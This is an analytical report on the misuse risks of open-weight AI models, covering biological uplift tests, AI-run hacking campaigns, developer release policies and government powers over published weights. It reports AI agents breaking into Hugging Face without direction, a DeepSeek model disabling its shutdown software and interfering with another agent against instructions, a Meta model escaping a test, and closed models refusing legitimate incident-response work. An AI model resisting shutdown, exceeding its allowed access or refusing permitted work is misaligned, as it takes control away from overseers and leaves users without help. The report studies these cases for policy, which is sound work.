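The trial can't support that conclusion. It had no group working with the internet alone, so it could not measure uplift from either model. With only ten people per group, it could easily miss an effect that mattered. The averages and medians also obscure the most interesting result, the score of 56. The danger comes from the few people who succeed in misusing a model. One person in ten produced a partly credible plan in an afternoon, and a follow-up should find out why. The reason might have been the model, unusual persistence, or knowledge that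 the recruiters had missed.

Evidence about chemical weapons is much thinner. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared groups with and without a model's help on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear problems, and had experts assess the results. For chemical weapons, it detected no gain in scientific quality. But when people used the model to improve existing plans, the gain on the practical side came close to the level the researchers considered material. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. Meta's assessment covered chemical and biological weapons together but focused on biological agents. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much a model like Kimi K2.5 would help with either kind of weapon, and Casper and colleagues say the same about the added risk from open-weight models in general.

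### Why biological findings leave fewer options

UK AISI and CAISI could watch Kimi K3 complete an attack on a simulated network. Nobody can ethically run the biological equivalent, so testers rely on quizzes, written plans and harmless viruses. Biological findings are therefore usually less certain, and the people who receive them can do less in response.

When a model is good at exploiting browsers, browser makers can look for the flaws and fix them, sometimes with the same model's help. Nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses in the same way. The closest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine, and even in the Covid-19 pandemic the first vaccines took most of a year to reach the public. Defenders also can't prepare a vaccine for every possible threat in advance. Nobody can withdraw biological knowledge or published weights once people have them.

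The most useful defences therefore work on the steps between a plan and a weapon. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that RAND recommends several layers of protection, including restricting access, screening orders for the ingredients of a weapon, detecting misuse, and preparing to respond. Public health agencies that detect outbreaks early and treat patients quickly reduce the harm from both natural diseases and attacks, whatever tools the attacker used, so a government can act on a biological finding without settling how much uplift the model gives.

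One of these layers, the screening of DNA orders, can be repaired in much the same way as software, because flaws can be reported to companies that want to fix them. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against databases of dangerous sequences. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how an international team found weaknesses that AI tools had created in this screening and helped to fix them. Reflection AI tested whether its thirteen models could get sequences past screening software, and none averaged half marks. The tests used ten sequences and locally installed tools, and nobody ordered any DNA, so the results do not show how well real screening works, but they do give screening companies a reason to run their own checks. Governments are also tightening the rules, and the United States has introduced new ones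 for orders of synthetic DNA.

The details of most other biological findings are themselves dangerous. A report on a software flaw helps users decide what to fix, but a detailed account of a model's good advice on making a pathogen would mainly help someone who wanted to make it. Testers can publish scores and refusal rates, but they have to share the answers privately with a few people who can judge them.

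Bloomfield and colleagues explain that American export controls can apply when a tester shares sensitive biological information with a foreign citizen, even one in the same San Francisco office. Permission can take a month or more, which makes sharing difficult because companies often test their models in weeks. Commerce Department rules often let testers share with people from allied countries without a licence. The State Department's stricter rules for military technology require authorisation for almost any foreigner, including citizens of allies such as Britain. Information that is already public is generally exempt, but confidential test results usually are not.

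These rules especially affect models like Kimi K2.5, whose developer, Moonshot, is in Beijing. An American tester who found that the model gave accurate help with a pathogen might need a licence before sending Moonshot the evidence. Without one, the tester could safely share little more than a score, and Moonshot's engineers would have to find the problem again.

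## How attackers and defenders have used released models

Tests suggest what people could do with released models, and security companies have begun to record actual use, mostly in hacking, where attackers leave traces on other people's computers. The best-known case became public on 29 October 2026, when the American security company CrowdStrike reported a spying campaign run mainly on DeepSeek.

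### The Vapor Panda campaign

CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to Vapor Panda, its name for a hacking group that it links to China. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies.

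The number of these attacks that succeeded is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company gave the news site CyberScoop a figure of about 140, but this seems to include break-ins of which CrowdStrike is only moderately confident.

The hackers used ARTEX, a program that connects an AI model to hacking tools, keeps a shared record of its findings, and divides the work among several agents. A person set the goals and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points, while the agents chose and sent the commands. Their techniques were familiar, and the main change was speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person typing by hand typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could send more than 1,500. When one route failed, the agents tried another, so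 a single operator could pursue many targets at once.

In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator also gave the agent a file stolen from the body's mail server in 2022. The file contained keys that staff had probably never changed, and the agent used them to read people's email. A human hacker could have done the same, and replacing the keys would have stopped either. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists CrowdStrike's advice, which starts with replacing keys after any suspected leak. Organisations can do this without knowing which model the attackers had.

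It is unclear from press coverage how CrowdStrike determined that the hackers used DeepSeek. The most likely source is the transcripts it recovered of the operator's instructions, but CrowdStrike could not identify a second commercial model that the hackers used. It is also unclear which version of DeepSeek they had, and whether they ran the weights themselves or paid for access through DeepSeek or another host. If they used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have seen and closed their accounts, and publishing the weights made no difference to this campaign.

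In one intrusion, the agents that planned the work read about 1.4 billion tokens. UK AISI and CAISI had stopped each of Kimi K3's attempts on their simulated network at 100 million tokens. The counts may not be strictly comparable, because agents often reread the same records, but they suggest that real attackers will use far more computing on a target than the testers allowed.

Experts disagreed about the skill involved. Meyers said it was the first time CrowdStrike had seen a state-linked group use agents on this scale. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. If Nambiar is right, the campaign is more worrying in one respect, because people with little skill reached foreign ministries. He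 also said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement, but that can be true only of deliberate attacks, since OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face in July without anyone directing them.

### Other recorded attacks

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The firm had obtained scripts and logs from the hackers. One group had used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another had used it to map a company's internet domains. A third had used a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek. The increase in attacks is weaker evidence that AI helped the groups, because they may also have hired more people or received more orders.

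TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Chinese hackers chose DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has few safeguards against hacking. The firm had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* mentions a group that used models from Moonshot, Anthropic and SpaceX against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, though the Moonshot model may not have been K3.

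Attackers have used closed models as well. NDTV reports that a small company selling hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and that another group used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. In South Korea, a 26-year-old allegedly hacked several banks with Claude Code and a Chinese open-source tool. Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has used "major frontier systems" since 2023 to make its bombs deadlier and study failed attacks, according to interviews with 27 former members reported in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

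ARTEX has been as hard to withdraw as a set of model weights. Its developer took the code down in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. Microsoft found another Chinese-linked group using ARTEX. In several cases, the group went from choosing a target to having privileged access to the target's cloud systems in under three hours.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

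OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's monitoring, which also uses AI, detected the attack, and staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried closed models through the providers' services. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

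The staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The comparison seems to be with people reading the logs unaided, so it mostly measures the value of AI for this work and doesn't show how fast a closed model would have been if it had helped. GLM-5.2 later deciphered most of the agents' encrypted instructions for a fuller account, which covers about 17,600 actions and is excerpted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

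The gain in confidentiality is easier to establish. Attack logs contain stolen credentials, some of which may still work, so a company responding to a break-in has good reason not to share them. Hugging Face says no attacker data or credentials left its systems during the GLM-5.2 analysis. The earlier requests to closed models presumably sent some of that material to the providers before safeguards blocked the requests.

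Although Hugging Face stressed that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", others used it to argue against them. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). But looser limits for everyone would help attackers too. Developers of closed models could instead give vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 for selected partners. This would prevent the refusals, though the logs would still go to an outside company.

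Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the abilities that attackers have. His business is built around open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice, but a small firm would probably have to rent GLM-5.2 from a host and give up much of the confidentiality. The company advises defenders to choose a capable model, check it and have it running before an attack, which is sound advice for anyone who can follow it.

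### What the releases added

The marginal risk of DeepSeek's releases depends on what Vapor Panda would have used without them. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and attackers have misused both companies' models. With those, the group would have had to get past stricter safeguards and would have risked losing its accounts. DeepSeek's main advantage was probably that it had fewer restrictions, since CAISI and UK AISI had found its models weaker at hacking than the best American ones.

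A group working for the Chinese state might also have access to a Chinese model that the public cannot download. If so, publishing the weights helps criminals more than it helps government hackers. Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August, but it is not clear which models they connected it to.

Anyone who discounts the harm of a new release because attackers already had similar models should discount its benefit to defenders in the same way. GLM-5.2 was less than four weeks old when the agents reached Hugging Face, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had been public since April. Hugging Face didn't report whether an older open-weight model could have read the logs nearly as well. If one could, most of the benefit came from having some capable open-weight model available, and the release of GLM-5.2 added convenience. Graphistry's tests of incident investigation offer some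 evidence, though, that GLM-5.2 was especially useful.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that open-weight models favour attackers over defenders. These two cases can't settle whether that is true. Hugging Face succeeded in working out the damage after a break-in, which is valuable but less so than preventing one. Defenders can also use such models to find and fix weaknesses before an attack, but those successes are rarely reported.

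### What outsiders can see

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what. The developer can also close an account and publish a report about it. Big Technology notes that much of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the AI companies themselves. This distorts any count of cases. Claude and ChatGPT appear often in the public record partly because Anthropic and OpenAI can look for misuse, and nobody can monitor privately run copies of DeepSeek in the same way.

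Monitoring does not always catch an attack in time. OpenAI's own agents spent days attacking Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff reportedly began to see signs of this in their systems only on the weekend of 18 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Banning users also has limits, because they can open another account or download an open-weight model.

Victims may be unable to tell which model an attacker used. Help Net Security describes a separate campaign, reported by the security firm Kaspersky, against schools and other educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The model ran on the attackers' server, while the program on the victims' machines contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received. Victims may guess from an attack's speed that AI is involved. Google's researchers, for example, recorded ARTEX producing 27 events in 23 seconds. Leftover file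 names may identify ARTEX, but neither clue identifies the model behind it.

On 16 July, Hugging Face had an unusually complete record of its intruder's actions but still did not know which model was responsible or whether it was open or closed. It found out because OpenAI discovered the activity in its own systems and disclosed it on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). If the agents had been running on a private copy of an open-weight model, no developer would have had records to check.

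Researchers have therefore firmly identified attackers' use of open-weight models mostly by obtaining the attackers' own material. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts, and TeamT5 obtained logs. Researchers learned about the company that consulted ChatGPT from thousands of screenshots on a shared drive the company had left open to the public. These methods mostly catch careless attackers, who may not be typical.

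Outsiders can also count downloads, track traffic through some hosts, and search for altered versions. The computer scientist Stephen Casper says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that Hugging Face lists about 15,000 models that people have altered to remove refusals. Outsiders can't tell from these figures what people ask private copies, or how often those copies fail to help.

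An absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Suppose that people have used such a model in 20 serious attacks, and that investigators have a 5% chance of tracing each one to the model. The chance that they trace none is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the model were closed and its developer had a 50% chance of catching each attack, the chance of catching none would be about one in a million. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why an absence of reports is much stronger evidence of safety for a closed model than for an open one.

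A lack of reported cases is even weaker evidence that models aren't being misused for biology than for hacking. A hacker has to access someone else's computer, but a person who asks a private copy of a model about a pathogen leaves no trace that others could find until they order materials or harm someone. Very large attacks are an exception because everybody would notice them, and none has been tied to an open-weight model. That is some reassurance about past models, but little evidence about stronger, more recent ones.

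### Predictions from the Belfer Center

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published on 15 October, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center imagine that such an attack has already happened and examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. To make the danger more testable, they end with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Casper described some of the paper's main expectations in his Harvard Gazette interview.

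By his definition, a terrorist attack is major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars' worth of damage. Vapor Panda's campaign would not count, however much damage it did, because it was espionage. Attacks by groups that were already deadly are harder to classify. Boko Haram had killed more than 50 people in single attacks before AI chatbots existed. If it does so again with a bomb that a chatbot helped to improve, researchers will have to decide how much the AI must have contributed for the attack to count as AI-enabled.

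Casper expects the first such event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This prediction would be wrong mainly if the attack came through a well-protected closed model. The part about closed models gained support on 18 November 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said its investigators had got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The news site also reports that known terrorist use of AI had not yet led to the kind of mass-casualty attack that AI safety experts warn about.

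Even after an attack, the prediction could be hard to confirm. Police would need the attackers' devices or a confession to learn that the attack involved a private copy of a model, whereas the developer of a closed model could search its records. If investigators found no link to any model, the attack might never count as AI-enabled.

His most testable forecast is that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "by around Christmas". He says open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, and those two came out in June and July 2026. To check the forecast, testers would have to run the open and closed models on the same tasks and decide beforehand what counts as a match. The conflicting results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 show how much the answer can depend on the choice of test.

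## How developers changed later releases

Whatever DeepSeek learned from the Vapor Panda campaign, it could not change the copies of its models that people already had, only how it built and published later ones. In the second half of 2026, DeepSeek and four other Chinese developers (Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai) each changed how they built or published new models. OpenAI had taken a more drastic step a year earlier, when it tried to find out how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss before publishing it.

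### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most testers evaluate a model without training it further. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published on 5 August 2025, describes how the company's researchers instead trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model). They trained the biology copies on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let them browse the web. They trained the hacking copies on puzzles like those in Cybench.

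Even after this training, the copies did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" for both subjects under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

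OpenAI defined the "High" level itself, and it stays the same unless the company changes it, but the comparison with other open-weight models dates from August 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. "Worst case" also means the worst that OpenAI's own staff could produce with the methods and computing they had that summer. Someone with the weights can keep trying for years, using methods that nobody had thought of in 2025. A model that is good at puzzles may also be better or worse at attacking a real network.

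Still, the study estimated what an attacker could eventually get from the weights, which an ordinary test doesn't do. OpenAI hoped that other developers would use the approach, but published tests of later open-weight models, including CAISI's and UK AISI's, have mostly not gone that far. In its biology comparison, Reflection AI ran every model at the developer's recommended settings and the highest reasoning effort, which draws out much of a model's ability but doesn't change its weights. Some developers may be reluctant to use the approach because they would have to build a dangerous version of their own model and then keep anyone from stealing it.

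### Four releases in late 2026

According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems after it had built GLM-5.3 and before it published the weights in August. CAISI later called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, so there was good reason to warn them. Warnings have an advantage over changes to the model, because a repaired system stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. But they help only with the weaknesses that Z.ai found, and only if organisations acted in time. Ding and Anderson don't quote Z.ai on this or say how many organisations it warned or how long they had to fix the weaknesses.

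When Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, it said it had removed material related to hacking from the model's training text and practice tasks, while keeping general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, by Moonshot's own measurement, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. If the score is the share of tasks solved, K3.1 Pro failed twice as often, on 19% of tasks compared with 9.5%.

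That is a real reduction, though nobody outside Moonshot has verified it. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, K3, so by Moonshot's own account an attacker who switched to the new model would gain hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI had already judged K3 able to attack small, weakly defended companies. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes the best closed models, K3 would easily have met that aim, as would nearly every open-weight model so far.

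Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, first on its own service. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company kept defensive material in the training data, such as how to find and fix software flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's security staff found no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of break-ins, and the company said the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Unlike Moonshot, Tencent gave no score for a version without the restrictions, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

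Tencent planned to publish the model's weights later, together with a report on its safety tests. In the meantime, the Israeli-American company Alice and Beijing's Fangcun AI were assessing the model's risks, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. A bad result could still have stopped the release of the weights.

The filter may make the model less useful to defenders. A shorter version of the story from Reuters lists reverse engineering among the subjects that Tencent removed. Investigators routinely use reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Hugging Face's staff relied on related skills when they used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at their company, and a model without that training might have helped them less.

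Alibaba went furthest, launching the full version of its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Ding and Anderson present this as one of several moves to limit the help that models give hackers, but they quote no explanation from Alibaba. A company that sells access to its best model also has a commercial reason to withhold the weights. The earlier Qwen weights and the many models people have built on them remain in circulation.

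Ding and Anderson connect the changes to China's draft export rules on AI hacking tools, which the Ministry of Commerce proposed in October. The rules can't explain all of the changes. Z.ai's warnings came two months before the draft. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared, and a week is too short to filter the data for a model with around three trillion parameters and then train it, though Moonshot may have known the rules were coming.

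### How well filtered training lasts

Moonshot and Tencent chose to filter training data because the effect should last after the weights are published. Removing a model's refusals only exposes abilities it already has, and a model that was never trained on the filtered material has much less to expose.

The best experimental support for filtering training data comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered the data before training their models and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of hostile training, each a small adjustment of the weights, on up to 300 million tokens of text. They were the most resistant models in every comparison except one. One type of attack worked surprisingly well on a multiple-choice test but did not work on a fill-in-the-blank test.

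The researchers also trained the models further on Wikipedia text to test the effect of harmless use, such as a company training a model on its own documents. This weakened two competing safeguards but didn't change the filtered models' scores on the stand-in test for biological threats. Combining filtering with those safeguards gave stronger protection than filtering alone.

It is unclear how much 300 million tokens of training would deter anyone. Vapor Panda's planning agents read more than four times as many in a single intrusion. Training on a token costs more than reading it, and a model as large as K3 needs expensive hardware, but a government could pay for far more training than the experiment included. Filtering makes misuse slower and more expensive, but the experiment does not show that it makes misuse impossible.

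Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, although Chinese developers have discussed it mainly in connection with hacking. Much of what *Deep Ignorance* removed was specialised knowledge that a model is unlikely to work out by itself. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept, and K3.1 Pro still scored 81%. In either field, an agent with a web browser can look up some of what its training left out.

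Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, called removing offensive material "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" and said no method completely eliminates the risk. His firm helped assess Hy4, so he has a stake in the question, but his view seems a fair reading of the evidence.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek was late to publish safety tests of its models. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported, citing a source, that the company had tested its models internally for frontier risks, but DeepSeek had published no results. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of such tests in the documents for the new V3.2 model. The article described V3.2 as probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but called skipping the tests, if DeepSeek had done so, extremely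 irresponsible.

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October 2026, and Fangcun AI independently ran 34 evaluations of how an agent built on it behaves. In one evaluation, the model received a warning that a shutdown was imminent. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of these tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interference.

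The drop from 39% to 2% is useful to anyone running a copy, since adding an instruction takes seconds and needs no new version of the model. A 2% rate is still too high for an agent in charge of something important, which needs an off switch it can't reach. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so the rates in normal use could be higher or lower.

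DeepSeek paid for the next assessment itself. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation that had written a risk framework with Z.ai, examined the August version of V4 Pro and published its findings in late November. DeepSeek promised not to review, change or veto them, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one. The model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, but it too resisted being switched off in some cases.

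Concordia has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, according to Báo Mới, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Still, its report does not seem biased in DeepSeek's favour, since it warns that the improvements rest on safeguards that a skilled malicious user can get around. The report came out more than three months after the version it covers, so it could inform users and guide DeepSeek's next release but could not affect the decision to publish.

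### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for managing what it calls systemic risks. The rules apply to both published weights and DeepSeek's own service, and cover four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi.

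DeepSeek's testers first establish what a model can do in each area. Then they examine whether it tends to do those things, and whether the protections on the service, or in the published weights, reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's level in each area determines what must happen before DeepSeek publishes the weights.

| Level | How the model compares with others | Conditions for publishing the weights |
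|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model in a set of open-weight models | None beyond the evaluation itself |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below a set of frontier models | Red-line analysis; strict protections, preferably ones that last after release; testing without guardrails; the ethics committee's approval; staged release considered |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier set | Red-line analysis that leaves a documented safety margin |

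A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after all protections with a limit that DeepSeek has decided not to cross. At L3, the company must record how far the risk falls below that limit, and it may not publish the weights if there is no margin. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model at all. DeepSeek's previous documents did not mention such tests.

"Testing without guardrails" could mean only switching off the filters on DeepSeek's servers. Elsewhere in the rules, DeepSeek calls these filters "external guardrails" and treats the model's trained refusals as a separate layer. If the refusals stay active during the test, they will lower the scores, and an attacker could get more out of the weights than DeepSeek measured. OpenAI's procedure with gpt-oss would avoid that problem, but 程 does not report that DeepSeek requires anything like it.

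An ethics committee of at least seven people supervises the rules. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. All of them seem to be employees, so they would be approving L2 releases that their own employer wants to make. They may still be strict, but that would be easier to believe if the committee included an outsider or published a record of its decisions.

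After release, DeepSeek promises to follow public reports and research about its models and to receive complaints through published contact channels. A working channel would be useful, as Mindgard had received no reply from Moonshot about Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card with every release, stating which risk areas it tested, what it and any outside testers found, and why it decided to publish the model. Its licence will forbid the harms that the rules cover, but this will not stop people who intend to cause them.

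### Levels that depend on rivals

Because the levels depend on other companies' models, a model can move to a lower level without changing. For example, a model that solves 60% of a hacking test would be at L3 if the best closed model solved 58%, and DeepSeek would need a documented safety margin to publish it. If a new closed model then solved 75% while the best open-weight model solved 50%, DeepSeek's model would drop to L2. If a rival then released an open-weight model that solved 65%, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1, and DeepSeek could release it without any red-line analysis.

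Comparing models this way makes sense as a rough guide to marginal risk, since an L1 model by definition can't exceed the capabilities of open-weight models already released. But it lets the least cautious developer, by releasing a more capable model first, decide when everyone else may skip the harder checks. OpenAI justified gpt-oss partly by comparing it with the open-weight models of 2025, and a year later Reflection AI included gpt-oss-120b among the models it compared with Beam.

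The upper threshold rises each time Anthropic or OpenAI improves its best model, which is a less obvious fault because it lets DeepSeek publish stronger weights at L2. The frontier set presumably consists mostly of closed models, which attackers can't use freely as they could DeepSeek's weights. Open-weight models have usually trailed the frontier by four to eight months, so few of them would reach L3.

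The choice of test could change the level of the August version of V4 Pro. According to scores quoted in OhmyNews' *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가*, it got 83.3 on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, just above Claude Fable 5's 83.1, and 62.7 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, below Fable 5's 70.0. If Fable 5 belonged to the frontier set, the CyberGym result would have made V4 Pro an L3 model for cyberattacks, while the DeepSWE result points to L2. Neither 程 nor the Chinese news site IT之家 names the models in the two sets or the tests that decide the level. 程 writes that DeepSeek compares the models' risk, while IT之家 writes that it compares their capability. If DeepSeek compares risk, a model with strong refusals might rank lower than it should, because people can remove the refusals.

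A ranking also misses faults that all models share. Li said Fangcun's test of V4.1 Flash was meant to highlight problems common to large models, not ones specific to DeepSeek, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. If most models sometimes disable their own shutdown software, a new model that does so slightly less often than the worst open-weight model would qualify for L1 on loss of control.

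Other developers have similar clauses. One developer's policy, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), appears to drop certain duties to guard unreleased weights once a better open-weight model is available. This exemption makes sense for preventing theft, since thieves would gain little from such weights, but less sense as a test of whether a model is safe to publish.

DeepSeek's rules partly address this problem. For each harm, the company will record both the risk a new model adds and the cumulative contribution, which could reveal a long series of small increases. But the red-line analysis, the only check against a fixed limit, is required only from L2 upward. DeepSeek could close this gap by requiring the analysis for any model above a set level of ability, regardless of how strong rival models are. It could also list the reference models and their scores in each model card so that outsiders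 could work out the level themselves.

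## What governments can do once weights are public

DeepSeek can change its release policy at any time, and other developers aren't required to have one. Governments can bind developers by law, but they can't delete weights from computers they don't know about. They can still put pressure on the companies and offices that run copies openly, influence what developers publish next, and protect the people attackers are likely to target.

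In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government not restrict the publication of weights for the time being, but collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of that advice, warned that rival countries could learn from open models how to build their own, which could undercut American controls on chip exports.

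### The European Union's power to order a recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.

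The EU AI Act spares developers of open models some paperwork, but not if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the most heavily trained Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10^25, so they probably qualify. If so, their developers must appoint a representative in the EU.

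If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall K3, Moonshot could close its own service to Europeans, take down its official download page and end its agreements with European hosts. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Moonshot could do none of these to a copy on a stranger's machine.

The order would also bind only the provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing, so people who publish altered versions would usually not have a provider's duties.

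Article 93 is most useful before release, when a developer with European customers still has that business to lose. A company in Beijing with few European sales could ignore both the order and the fine.

### Voluntary review in the United States

A United States government order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of AI models before release. Few details of the review are public, but it apparently excludes both Chinese and American open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

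If MacCarthy is right, the government reviews only the models that developers can still correct after release. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it opened the model to customers. The company planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would apparently put that version outside the review.

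The review is also not entirely voluntary. MacCarthy notes that a company that refuses to cooperate may face export controls, as Anthropic did in June. That threat means little to a foreign developer that holds its weights abroad and plans to give them away. Including foreign models would therefore require another incentive, and he suggests making access to the American market depend on passing the review.

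### The industry letter and the replies

Much of the lobbying in July 2026 was a response to rumours that the Trump administration would ban Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July more than 70 companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A later version lists about 270, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

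Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 supports the point about defenders. The point about fixing faults applies only to people who want the fix, so it doesn't apply to attackers.

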